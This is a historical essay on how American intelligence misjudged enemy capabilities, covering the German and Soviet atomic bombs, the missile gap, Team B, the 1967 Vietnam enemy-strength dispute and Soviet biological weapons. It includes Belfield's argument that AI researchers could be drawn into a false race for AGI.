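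Hillenkoetter set up a panel to find out why the estimate had been wrong. He left at the end of 1950, after ORE had also failed to foresee the Korean War, and the CIA replaced the office with a longer-lasting Directorate of Intelligence. The bomb also became a separate subject of intelligence work. The papers in CIA's *Office of Scientific Intelligence* include a 1954 national estimate devoted entirely to the Soviet atomic energy programme.

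## The German atomic bomb and the missile gap as overestimates

American intelligence expected the Soviet atomic bomb about four years later than it came. It had recently overestimated Germany's bomb project, and a decade later it overestimated the Soviet missile force. During the Second World War the Americans feared a German bomb, but the German project never got beyond research. In early 1960 American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) ready on launchers by the middle of 1961, when it actually had four.

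### How the Allies came to fear a German bomb

The fear was reasonable. German chemists had discovered in late 1938 that uranium atoms could be split, and Germany's early conquests gave it foreign laboratories and the Norwegian plant that made heavy water. Timothy McDonnell, in the roundtable by Jackson and colleagues, mentions the "aura of German science", which drove many American scientists "almost to panic". Some of the most worried were Jewish refugees from Europe. In August 1939 two of them, Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein, wrote to President Roosevelt urging him to support atomic research.

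Germany considered a large atomic bomb project in 1942 and decided against it. *Are you really in a race?* (Haydn Belfield, 2022) dates the decision to June and gives three reasons. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war. Other arms production needed the materials and workers. Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The first two reasons would have been enough. The third deserves less weight because it comes largely from Speer's postwar memoirs.

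Research continued on a small scale and was still basic in the spring of 1945. The German physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction in a reactor, which the Americans had done in December 1942, and they had no plant to separate uranium-235 in quantity. Without plutonium or enriched uranium, Heisenberg could not have been close to a bomb, although some later accounts say he was. Historians have argued for decades about whether he wanted to build one.

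### What British intelligence and Alsos found

The Americans began looking for a German atomic bomb project at about the time Germany gave up on building a bomb. In the summer of 1942, worried scientists persuaded Vannevar Bush, who ran the wartime research office, to set up the country's first scientific intelligence programme. The programme achieved little until September 1943, when General Groves took it over as part of the Manhattan Project.

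By then there was evidence that the fear was mistaken. British codebreakers read thousands of German messages and found no compelling sign of work on a bomb. Joshua Rovner, in the same roundtable, writes that the Americans undervalued this finding because they had no direct access to the source. Groves and his staff also noticed that German physicists were publishing on topics that the United States censored. They concluded that the Nazis must be doing this to make outsiders think that nothing secret was going on.

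This reasoning is flawed. Suppose physicists would stop publishing 80% of the time if their country had a secret bomb programme, and 20% of the time if it did not. An analyst who starts out thinking a programme is 50% likely should raise that to 80% if the physicists stop publishing and lower it to 20% if they don't. The lower estimate already allows for a government that publishes to deceive. Groves's staff treated a lack of evidence as a sign of good German security, and evidence against a bomb programme as a German trick, so nothing they could learn from a distance would have lowered their estimate.

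They changed their minds only when they could examine German documents directly. The Alsos mission, a small unit of soldiers and scientists, followed the Allied armies into Europe to find German physicists and their papers. In November 1944 it captured documents in Strasbourg that convinced its members Germany would not get the bomb. Rovner suspects that Groves's organisation was slow to see this because it existed only to look for a German bomb. The British codebreakers, and an American spy service with a good source on German physics, had wider duties and may have sensed this months earlier.

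Rovner excuses this false alarm because the Allies were already committed to destroying the Nazi regime. That seems right, although the alarm had harmful consequences. Between October 1942 and February 1944 the Allies sent three commando raids and 140 heavy bombers against the Norwegian heavy-water plant and its stocks. In December 1944, a month after Strasbourg, an American agent took a pistol to a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich, ready to kill him. The agent decided that Germany had no advanced programme and left Heisenberg alone.

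Correcting the overestimate hardly affected the American programme. According to McDonnell, work on the bomb continued at the same pace, and officials began to justify it by the possibility that the Soviet Union would become an enemy. In the autumn of 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned from a British associate that there was no German programme to deter, and resigned, the only scientist to do so. According to Belfield, who follows Daniel Ellsberg, the authorities threatened to deport Rotblat if he revealed his reasons, in case others followed him. A commenter on Belfield's essay pointed out that the other scientists at Los Alamos could have had the same information. By then they were deep in a project that was close to succeeding.

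### The missile gap in numbers

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In a special national estimate that December, the CIA (1957) judged that the Soviets would probably have up to ten prototype ICBMs in service between mid-1958 and mid-1959. It estimated that they could have 100 about a year after that, and 500 within two or at most three years of the first ten. Americans began to speak of a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour.

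*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal CIA history, compares the later estimates with the number of launchers that analysts eventually established. The estimates are now public. The table's figures for February 1960 are in *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (Office of the Historian, 1960), and those for September 1961 are in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961).

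| Date of the estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961: main estimate | Mid-1961: Air Force | Mid-1963: main estimate | Mid-1963: Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (for that month) | About 50 | 75–125 | About 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 91 | 91 |

In February 1960, American intelligence agencies all overestimated the number of missiles the Soviet Union would have in mid-1961 by a factor of at least 35. The Air Force is often blamed for the missile gap, and its long-range estimates were much the worst, but its estimate for mid-1961 was within the range that the other agencies accepted.

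In August 1960 the agencies stopped trying to agree on a single figure. The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* shows them choosing among three hypothetical Soviet programmes for mid-1963. The director of central intelligence chose the one with 400 launchers, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. Even 200 was more than double the number the Soviets eventually had. By June 1961 the Army and Navy correctly estimated that the Soviets had only "a few".

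The same agencies were much more accurate about the shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe and Asia. In February 1960 they expected about 250 launchers for these by mid-1961, and in September 1961, with far better evidence, they estimated 250 to 300. The Soviets were building a large missile force, but most of the missiles could not reach the United States. The errors in the ICBM estimates therefore had a more specific cause than a general habit of exaggerating Soviet strength.

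### From what the Soviets could build to what they were building

The December 1957 estimate described what the Soviets *could* produce. In a re-examination the following November, the CIA (1958) warned that the figures of 10, 100 and 500 missiles were arbitrary and did not represent Soviet goals. The warning had little effect. Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, remembered that summer's secret predictions as several hundred Soviet ICBMs, almost certainly by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. In 1959 the secretary of defence testified that the Soviets "could have" three times as many missiles as the United States in the near future.

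Meanwhile the Soviets were testing fewer missiles than expected. A chronology by the CIA (1959) records that during 1958 analysts pushed back their estimated date for the first operational missiles by six months, because they had seen only three more successful long-range firings. In August 1959 a panel of outside engineers and officers reviewed the evidence for Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence. The panel had expected a total of 30 to 40 tests by then, but there had been 25. It concluded that the programme was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort, but still thought the Soviets could have 400 to 500 missiles operational by late 1962.

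The February 1960 estimate was meant to correct the earlier method. Thomas Gates, the new secretary of defence, told Congress that the agencies now judged what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. But nobody had good evidence of Soviet intentions either. The drafters estimated how many missiles the Soviets would build partly by working out how many they would need for purposes such as destroying American bomber bases. They also tied the low end of their range to the output of one factory and the high end to that of two. The estimate still largely reflected what a well-supplied Soviet planner with American targets in mind might want.

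The Air Force took this reasoning furthest. Its intelligence chief argued that the Soviets wanted superiority so decisive that they could dictate terms to the United States or destroy it, not just enough missiles to deter an attack or to strike first if they expected one. On that assumption, they would need a very large number of missiles, so the Air Force treated the failure to find them as a reason to look harder.

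All the agencies missed that the first Soviet ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, was a poor weapon. It was powerful and reliable, but its super-cold fuel could not stay in the missile for long, and each launching site needed an enormous amount of equipment. Around 1958 the Soviets apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller missile with storable fuel. Parkinson and Potter point out that the analysts had relied on their strongest evidence, that the Soviets kept testing the SS-6. The same rocket also launched Soviet spacecraft.

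### The sites that nobody could find

Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, told Dulles in February 1960 that the intelligence agencies had not identified a single Soviet ICBM launch site. Only 10 to 12 analysts in the CIA's intelligence directorate were working full-time on ICBM deployment. But Inlow lacked evidence more than staff, and he doubted that doubling or tripling the number of analysts would speed up the work much in the next year.

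The Air Force also had a long list of suspected launch sites that it had not shared with the interagency missile committee. The committee's chairman, an Air Force colonel, had to demand it from his own service. By April 1960 a joint group had reviewed about 95 locations. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam, and classed four as possible and none as probable. Sharing the list removed much bad evidence but did not end the dispute, and the Air Force raised its projections later that year.

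Supporters of the high figures replied, correctly, that American U-2 spy planes had not yet photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. But the absence of sites in the existing photographs was still evidence against a large programme. Suppose that 140 launchers needed 18 complexes of eight, the layout that analysts later assumed for newer missiles. Suppose also that the complexes were scattered at random and the photographs covered a tenth of the likely areas (an invented figure). The chance of missing all 18 would be 0.9 to the 18th power, or about 15%, compared with 90% if there were only one complex. An analyst who had considered these two possibilities equally likely should have lowered the probability of the large programme from 50% to about 14%. If the photographs had covered half the area, the chance of missing all 18 would have been about one in 262,000.

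Real sites needed railways, so they were not scattered at random, and analysts could fail to recognise a site they had photographed. American analysts did not firmly identify the SS-6 complex at Plesetsk until 1962. The true figure for the large programme should therefore have been higher than 14%, though it is hard to see how it could have stayed at its earlier level. The CIA's analysts also had reason for doubt because they had asked American contractors what building 500 operational missiles involved, and Inlow calculated that the Soviets would need up to 500,000 construction workers. An effort of that size should have left traces even in areas without photographs.

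In a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, the Army's intelligence chief argued that much of the direct evidence consisted of "negative indications", and that rejecting that evidence as insufficient led to unrealistic overestimates.

### Budgets, boasts and secrets

The dispute was also about money. The Air Force wanted bombers and missiles, and high estimates of the Soviet force helped it argue for them. Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate and say that they supported the short-term interests of the individual services. The Army and Navy were competing with the Air Force for funds, so they had reason to prefer low figures. Interest is therefore a poor guide to who was right. It also doesn't explain why the State Department, which had no missiles to buy, regularly chose figures above the main estimate or near the top of its range.

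Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged high estimates. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs. That June, Inlow and his colleague Edward Proctor accepted the claim as fact in a paper for their superiors. A year later the agencies still had no production figures and knew of no operational site. In the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (1960), they reasoned that the successful tests, and more frequent testing since early 1959, made Khrushchev's claim more credible.

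Analysts had seen a similar deception before, at a 1955 air display where the Soviets apparently flew the same ten heavy bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations, leading observers to think there were at least 20. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* (1996) says that analysts later blamed this deception for the "bomber gap" scare of the mid-1950s. Belfield adds that American estimates of the period ran to hundreds of long-range bombers, and that the Soviets built only 93 of the model in the display.

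Secrecy protected the high estimates from criticism. Dulles defended the new, lower figures before two Senate committees in January 1960, and the senators were sceptical. He could say little about how he knew of failed Soviet tests, because the sources were too sensitive. The public had even less information. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* (1981), an official's recollection, describes press reports that credited the Soviets with hundreds of operational launchers while the United States had none. John Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Belfield thinks it is still unclear how far Kennedy believed in it.

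Ellsberg later wrote that "my clearances had been my undoing," because the classified estimates had convinced him and his RAND colleagues that they were in a desperate race. The most confident underestimates of the Soviet bomb had also come from people with the best access to secret information. In both cases the secret papers contained errors, and few people who might have spotted the errors were allowed to read the papers.

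### How photographs closed the gap

A U-2 flight might have resolved the question of the missile gap sooner. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers on his way to photograph Plesetsk and another suspected missile site, which ended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. In August the Americans recovered the first usable film from a Corona spy satellite, and in December another Corona photographed an ICBM site. Corona's pictures were less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground.

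Other evidence supported the same conclusion. In October 1960 a new type of Soviet missile blew up on its launch pad and killed many people, including the commander of the Soviet missile forces. Over the following months, analysts worked out that the Soviets were developing a replacement for the SS-6. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM force hardly existed.

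The agencies lowered their estimate in June, but only to 50 to 100 launchers. They admitted they did not know whether they were finding few sites because of Soviet security or because few existed. By September they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They had found five confirmed or possible complexes, and many sites they had previously suspected turned out to be empty. They now estimated 10 to 25 launchers, which was still too high, but their new forecast of 75 to 125 for mid-1963 proved right. The Air Force dissented again.

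Ellsberg remembered the June estimate as giving exactly four Soviet missiles, and Belfield repeats this. Four is the correct number for mid-1961, but no national estimate that year gave it, and analysts established it only later. The difference matters a little, because Ellsberg's version implies that the agencies corrected their overestimate all at once. They actually lowered it in two steps, and both revised figures were still too high.

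### Belfield's argument and its critics

Belfield, who works on catastrophic risks, draws a general warning from the two cases. He argues that some of the best scientists and strategists of their generation twice believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy that had in fact decided not to race. In his view, their main achievement was to bring dangerous weapons into the world sooner. He suggests that the atomic bomb came perhaps a decade early and large ICBM forces about five years early.

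He wrote the essay for people who work on AI. He feared they would one day become convinced that a rival, most likely China, was about to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work, and would support a rushed project to get there first. He advised them to find out whether the rival is really racing, to be suspicious when officials insist on secrecy, and to remember that such projects cannot succeed without the experts, who can refuse to take part.

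A reader objected that Belfield had drawn his lessons from two cases that were both overestimates. The essay mentions that American forecasts predicted the Soviet bomb too late, but only in passing, and this does not affect its conclusions. Belfield accepted that two cases could not establish a pattern. He replied that he had not tried to find out whether overestimates or underestimates are more common, and wanted only to give people a cautionary tale to remember. That is a fair defence, but readers still cannot tell from the essay how often to expect a false race.

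Another commenter suspected hindsight, since in 1939 nobody could rule out a German bomb and the consequences of being second to Hitler would have been terrible. Belfield agreed that the scientists had arguably been right to start, given what they knew. He put more weight on the fact that neither American build-up stopped when better information arrived, in 1944 and 1961. This is the strongest part of his case, but it also weakens his advice to check whether the race is real, because the answer made little difference by the time anyone could check.

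His claims about timing are weaker. The fear of Germany clearly helped start the American bomb project, but the missile gap cannot have started the American ICBM programme. By Belfield's timeline, the United States attempted its first ICBM test in June 1957, more than two months before the first successful Soviet test. The scare may have made the American force larger and hurried its deployment, but we can only guess by how much.

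### Team B

By the 1970s some critics thought that American intelligence had overcorrected. Albert Wohlstetter's audit of past predictions had found that estimates of Soviet forces made after the missile gap were often too low. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of central intelligence, agreed to an experiment in which panels of outside experts, together known as Team B, would see the same secret evidence as the CIA's analysts and write competing assessments of Soviet strategic forces.

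The best-known panel, chaired by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, dealt with Soviet objectives. Its members were known to take a darker view of Soviet aims than the CIA did. They accused the CIA of mirror-imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did and so would be content to deter it. This criticism of the CIA's method had some merit, since Soviet military writing did treat nuclear war as something to prepare to win. The panel concluded that the Soviets were seeking superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

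The panel's judgments about weapons have proved unreliable. It expected the Soviets to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that number. It also found no evidence that the Soviets had a working system for detecting submarines without using sound, yet suggested that they might already have deployed one without the Americans noticing. Groves's staff had reasoned the same way about Germany. No such Soviet system has been found.

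In 1989 an internal CIA review found that the agency's own estimates from 1974 to 1986 had also generally overstated how fast the Soviets would modernise their strategic forces. Team B had therefore been wrong to push for higher estimates of Soviet hardware. A Senate committee complained in 1978 that Team B's panel on Soviet objectives represented only one part of the range of expert opinion. A panel of optimists might have come closer on the number of bombers, but the choice of members would still have determined its conclusions. The agencies had already tried disagreeing openly in August 1960, when they put three rival forecasts in a single document, but they needed photographs to decide among them.

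## Counting enemy forces in Vietnam, 1967

In 1967 American intelligence agencies disagreed about the size of the communist forces in South Vietnam. Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, wanted a single figure. The American military command in Saigon would not accept a total above 300,000, while many CIA analysts thought the true number was closer to 500,000. The national estimate of November 1967 stayed within the command's limit. Eleven weeks later communist forces attacked 39 of South Vietnam's 44 provincial capitals.

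The Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), under General William Westmoreland, kept the official order of battle, a tally of the enemy's units and numbers. Harold Ford's *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, an official CIA history completed in 1997, traces the dispute over it through the agency's files. Ford had drafted many earlier estimates on Vietnam and had friends among the CIA's analysts, so his harsh view of MACV needs some checking against other evidence.

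### A count from captured documents

CIA analyst Sam Adams began working on Vietnam in August 1965. In *Oral History Transcript* (1984), he described his question as whom to count as enemies south of the line dividing the two Vietnams.

He first became suspicious when he compared the enemy's losses with its size, as he explained in a 1982 CBS television documentary. The official total was about 280,000, but the communists seemed to be suffering about 150,000 casualties and 100,000 desertions a year. At that rate the Viet Cong, the communist forces of the south, would have had to replace nearly nine-tenths of their strength every year, so either the loss estimates were too high or the official total was too low.

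Captured documents suggested the official total was too low. One listed 50,000 guerrillas and militia in Binh Dinh province alone, far more than the official order of battle. In Phu Yen province, the CIA estimated that there were 1,400 communists, while the Viet Cong's own list had 11,000, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of December 21*. On 22 August 1966, Adams circulated a memorandum arguing that the official total could be too low by as many as 200,000. By December, after visiting Vietnam and reading many raw reports, he had raised his estimate of the total to 600,000.

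Adams's method had weaknesses. A few provinces may not represent a whole country, and a party organisation may list members who do very little. The CIA's Office of National Estimates never accepted his highest totals. But it also read the documents, and in January 1967 it told Helms that the Viet Cong's irregulars (guerrillas and militia) had probably numbered about 200,000 at the start of 1965 and had since grown to 250,000 or 300,000. MACV's figure was 100,000 to 120,000.

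Few people had studied the question. CIA officers generally considered counting the enemy to be MACV's job, and until April 1967 those who looked into it did so informally and occasionally. MACV had hardly studied the irregulars either. George Allen, a military analyst who later joined the CIA, recalled that its figure for them was still the "guesstimate" his team had made in Saigon in early 1962. MACV relied heavily on information from South Vietnamese province chiefs and generally did not use intercepted radio messages.

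Ford disputes Adams's later description of himself as a lone voice. George Carver, Helms's special assistant for Vietnam, advised in January 1967 that MACV's total should perhaps be doubled. A former colleague, reviewing a biography of Adams in CIA's *Who the Hell*, also recalled that many civilian and military analysts thought the numbers were far too low. Adams was the only one who continued to contest them after 1967.

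### Who counted as a fighter

CIA's *SNIE 14.3-1-67* (1967), an interim estimate, divided the communist organisation into regular forces, administrative service units, guerrillas, self-defence forces and political cadres. The regulars were North Vietnamese troops and the Viet Cong's full-time main and local forces. The estimate gave no numbers for the other four groups because analysts were still working out new figures.

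The worst disputes were over the self-defence forces, part-time hamlet militia, and the secret self-defence forces, their counterparts in government-held areas. Each side's total depended largely on whether it included them.

| Date | Who made the count | Communist forces in South Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| July 1966 | National estimate | 285,000–305,000 |
| December 1966 | Adams | 600,000 |
| May 1967 | MACV | 292,000 |
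| May 1967 | CIA, in a paper for the State Department | About 500,000, perhaps more |
| August 1967 | MACV, if it included both self-defence forces | 420,000–431,000 |
| September 1967 | Agreement in Saigon | 249,000, plus 85,000 political cadres; no figure for militia |
| November 1967 | National estimate | 118,000 regulars and 70,000–90,000 guerrillas; no figure for militia |

Ford adds up the November figures to get at most 208,000, and says this was well below the number the two sides had agreed on in September. He leaves out the administrative service units, which probably account for most of the difference.

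The August figure comes from a cable by General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, so the command knew what a fuller count would show. According to the historian Edwin Moïse's bibliography of the dispute, General Joseph McChristian, MACV's intelligence chief, had already sent his superiors a study in May 1967 with much higher estimates of the guerrillas and both kinds of militia.

### How the number came down

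The agencies tried to agree on a total at three conferences in 1967. The CIA and MACV seemed close to agreement after the first, in Honolulu in February, but they fell out when MACV's intelligence leadership changed, as Blood recounts in *Intelligence Drama*. General Phillip Davidson, who succeeded McChristian, was much less willing to raise the total.

In June Helms called the count "the most important disagreement about the war" and told the agencies to resolve it in a new national estimate. MACV's representatives could not compromise, because their superiors had already set the total. Colonel Gains Hawkins, who ran MACV's order-of-battle section, told Allen in July that he personally agreed with a figure of 500,000. According to Allen, he added, "our hands are tied; this is a command position".

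Because the ceiling was fixed, new evidence could not raise the total. Analysts who found more militia had to cut another category or stop counting the militia. In his cable of 20 August, Abrams asked to omit both self-defence forces from the estimate. He wrote that MACV had been "projecting an image of success" and that reporters would draw a gloomy and mistaken conclusion from a higher number.

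In September Carver took a team, including Adams, to Saigon to negotiate. On the 10th he cabled Helms that MACV was stonewalling and that Westmoreland seemed to have given instructions "tantamount to direct order" to stay below 300,000. The next day Robert Komer, who ran the American pacification programme in Vietnam, lectured Carver for an hour. Komer opposed putting any number on the irregulars because it would produce "a politically unacceptable total over 400,000". He also said that the CIA had only a few analysts on Vietnam and that none of them knew much about it. He was wrong about their knowledge, but their small number made them easy to disparage.

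Three days later Carver gave way. The 249,000 and the 85,000 political cadres total 334,000, which is over the ceiling, but each was below it when listed separately.

Accounts differ on whether Helms ordered the concession. Komer, Adams and Helms's biographer Thomas Powers all said he did. Carver said he had proposed the deal himself, without orders. Helms did not remember giving any, but said in 1992 that Carver knew his view that they needed to agree on figures and that it "didn't mean a damn" which ones. If so, Carver hardly needed an explicit order. Ford and Powers also point out that Helms was already in a bitter argument with the military over whether bombing North Vietnam was working, and had little desire for another.

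The bargaining continued for two more months. Well into the text, the drafters admitted that the enemy's whole military and political organisation was "of course considerably greater" than the military total. But the conclusions and the table gave only the lower numbers, which most senior readers would remember. Before publication, Adams told Helms that the paper would encourage self-delusion. Abbot Smith, the head of the Office of National Estimates, told Adams that Helms had accepted the military's figure and there was nothing they could do.

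In a later memorandum answering Adams's complaints, the CIA defended its treatment of him. It pointed out that he had presented his views to most of the senior officers responsible for analysis on Vietnam, and attributed many of his difficulties to his failure to win over his colleagues. Ford thinks that Adams's findings were generally more accurate than other officers' but that he hurt his case by overstating it. Adams was heard, unlike some of the CIA's early estimators, whose office had become isolated from the people it served. But he had no way to get his figure into the estimate once his superiors had traded it away.

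More analysts might have made the higher figure harder to dismiss in the spring. By September they would probably have made little difference, because Hawkins already believed the higher figure but could not use it.

### What the White House knew

Carver briefed Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, every Monday and met Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, almost as often. In April 1967, before Komer left the White House for Saigon, Carver told him that the enemy total might be as high as 500,000. That same month McNamara, who no longer trusted MACV's reports, asked the CIA for its own regular assessments.

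Johnson's advisers therefore knew about the dispute, and he heard about some of it himself. In October Ellsworth Bunker, the American ambassador in Saigon, warned the White House that a leak of statistics showing the enemy stronger than ever would be "devastating". On 21 November Rostow told Johnson that the press might seize on the "previous underestimate". The same day, Westmoreland told the National Press Club in Washington that the enemy's strength was steadily declining.

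Johnson did not receive a national estimate that included the higher total, either alone or alongside the lower one. The day after the estimate was published, Helms told Johnson that he had considered not issuing it because the figures were so sensitive. Six months later, in May 1968, Helms reported both totals to the White House, so the estimate could have included both.

Rostow also filtered what the president read. In September 1967 he asked the CIA for a list of only the favourable developments in the war. Helms sent one with a covering note protesting that the list was not a true picture, and Rostow removed the note before passing the list to Johnson.

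### The military's case

MACV had a reasonable objection to the higher total. A villager who laid traps and stood guard some nights was not equivalent to a North Vietnamese infantryman, so a total that included both was a poor measure of the enemy's ability to attack. The CIA (1967) and the other agencies said in the November estimate that the militia were "not offensive military forces". Evidence about the militia was also thin. R. Jack Smith, who headed the CIA's analytic directorate, thought it would have been "intellectually dishonest" to insist on a higher figure based on such "spongy" evidence.

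The fear of misleading the public also had some basis. If MACV had suddenly raised its public figure from 299,000 to more than 420,000, newspapers might well have reported that the enemy had grown by 40%, when the Americans had only changed how they counted.

But instead of leaving the militia out, the drafters could have listed them on a separate line, with a wide range and a warning that they were part-timers. Komer objected to giving any number for them at all, because readers could add it to the others. CIA officers in Saigon also argued that militia did work for the Viet Cong that uniformed, full-time troops did on the allied side, so comparisons that left out the militia were misleading too.

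The command's treatment of losses is harder to defend. The same estimate conceded that some of the communist dead were uncounted militia. Suppose, with invented numbers, that MACV lists 250,000 fighters and leaves out the militia. In a year, the listed forces gain 80,000 recruits, and the communists lose 100,000 people, 30,000 of them militia. If MACV subtracts all the losses from its list, its total falls to 230,000, even though the listed forces lost only 70,000 and grew to 260,000. Carver's staff told Helms in February 1968 that MACV's bookkeeping had "a built-in bias" towards underestimating the enemy.

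### What the Tet offensive showed

On 30 January 1968, during the Vietnamese new year holiday of Tet, communist forces began attacks across South Vietnam, including on Saigon. The surprise had more to do with the enemy's intentions than with its numbers. CIA analysts in Saigon had sent three warnings of a nationwide offensive in November and December. Carver forwarded the second to Rostow, noting that it was not the agency's considered view, and most Vietnam analysts at headquarters agreed with him. A better count would have made a large offensive seem more plausible, but it could not have revealed the date.

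Tet weakened the argument that the irregulars had no military importance. By 21 February the CIA judged that the enemy had used many of them, of various types. The offensive also exposed an error in the count of regular forces, which had seemed the most reliable. Carver had called those figures fairly reliable in April 1967. But CIA's *The Probable Strength of the Viet Cong Main and Local and North* (1968), a preliminary review, found that the regulars had probably numbered well over 160,000 when the attacks began, while MACV listed about 115,000. A dispute over part-timers cannot explain this undercount, because the review used MACV's own definition of regulars.

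MACV's claims about the battle were also hard to reconcile. It reported 38,600 enemy killed out of an attacking force of 77,000. At the usual ratio of three wounded for every two killed, the killed and wounded would have totaled 96,500, more than the whole force. In March Arthur Goldberg, one of the senior advisers Johnson had called in, asked "Who, then, are we fighting?" after hearing similar figures from a general.

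Ford goes a little too far in saying that the scope of the offensive validated the CIA's higher total. An army of 300,000 could also have sent 77,000 people into an attack, so the offensive is consistent with a total of 300,000, 500,000 or 600,000. Carver argued that the enemy's failure to follow up proved the September figures roughly right, but heavy losses would explain that failure equally well. The CIA and the military never agreed on a total. In May 1968 the CIA's estimate was 450,000 to 600,000, and the military's was 280,000 to 330,000.

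### The libel suit and the historians

In January 1982 CBS broadcast *The Uncounted Enemy*, the documentary in which Adams explained his arithmetic. It accused Westmoreland's command of deliberately distorting the count. Westmoreland sued CBS, Adams and others for $120 million. The trial began in late 1984, and he dropped the case in early 1985 before the jury reached a verdict.

The court never decided who was right, but the case put many documents and sworn statements on the record. McChristian and Hawkins both testified that they had known at the time that the ceiling was artificial and that the real total was almost certainly much higher. Their evidence is the strongest against the command, because both had been responsible for its figures. Colonel Daniel Graham, MACV's chief estimator in 1967, told Congress in 1975 that all the totals had been too high, including MACV's. Allen said Graham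 later confessed that he had never believed the 300,000 figure, but this account is less secure because Allen was a critic of MACV who gave evidence for CBS.

Moïse, who wrote a book about Tet and admits he is not neutral, thinks the documentary proved that officers had deliberately distorted the estimates. He faults it for implying that Johnson knew nothing, when the president seems to have known much of what MACV left out. He also faults it for casting doubt on the American military victory at Tet. Ford agrees that Tet was a military defeat for the communists, though a political victory.

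Historians still disagree about how far the dispute was an honest argument over definitions. The political scientist James Wirtz argued that it arose because different organisations had different ideas of who counted as a combatant, and suggested that Tet showed MACV's figures for combat forces were too high. Moïse calls the first claim a misunderstanding and the second preposterous. The definitions were a real problem, but they do not explain why MACV's officers had to keep their estimate under 300,000 whatever they found. The CIA's review of the regular forces is also strong evidence that MACV's figures were not too high.

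## Biological weapons in the Soviet Union and Iraq

Analysts struggle to tell a biological weapons plant from a civilian one, because a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and the same microbiologists and freeze-dryers can serve either purpose. The agencies had a similar problem in Vietnam, where they argued over whether a farmer who stood guard at night counted as a soldier. Civilians do much of the work in biology, as they do in AI. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the weapons but lets countries keep dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes, so finding anthrax in a laboratory is weak evidence of a weapons program. A country also doesn't need a large stockpile, because it can quickly grow more from a small frozen sample.

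Satellite photographs showed that the missile gap did not exist, but they cannot show whether a pharmaceutical plant is making biological weapons. For that, assessors usually need a truthful account from someone who has worked there. Western governments had no such source on the Soviet programme until 1989, and they greatly underestimated it. They also underestimated Iraq's programme before the Gulf War of 1991. Before the invasion of 2003 they overestimated it, largely because they believed an informant who was lying.

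### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected that people had inhaled spores from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city.

In the State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*, from about March 1980, an American committee on weapons intelligence rejected the innocent explanations, including a badly run vaccine programme, and saw a "high probability" that the Soviets still had an active weapons programme at the site. The State Department agreed that the accident had involved biological weapons stocks, but dissented because it saw too little evidence that the laboratory was still producing them. This distinction was reasonable, although the convention banned old stocks too.

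The dispute lasted more than a decade. Einsel (1988), in *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, told the CIA's deputy director about a public meeting at the US National Academy of Sciences where Soviet doctors again blamed the meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, then found their account plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team to the city, and the team's findings changed his mind.

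The team plotted where the victims had been and reported in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Farther south, livestock had died along the same line, which matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak. Bad meat would not have produced cases along the path of the wind. People kept falling ill for about ten weeks, long after the wind had changed. Critics cite this as evidence against an airborne release, but inhaled spores can lie dormant in the lungs for weeks before they cause disease.

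### Biopreparat

Compound 19 belonged to the military, so even a correct explanation of the outbreak revealed little about the rest of the Soviet programme. Much of the rest was inside Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation the Soviet government set up in the early 1970s, soon after signing the convention. Biopreparat made real vaccines and medicines, but its institutes also developed weapons for the defence ministry. They could explain their pathogens and tight security as normal for vaccine work.

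In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He described a network of laboratories and factories that Western agencies had not recognised as a single weapons programme. Biopreparat's deputy director, Kanatzhan Alibekov (later Ken Alibek), left for the United States in 1992. He said that Biopreparat had employed about 30,000 people at its height, and that its plants could have made hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime. Writers often say that the programme was ten times as large as the West had thought. That figure is rough because Western agencies had never had a reliable count, but they clearly underestimated the programme by a wide margin.

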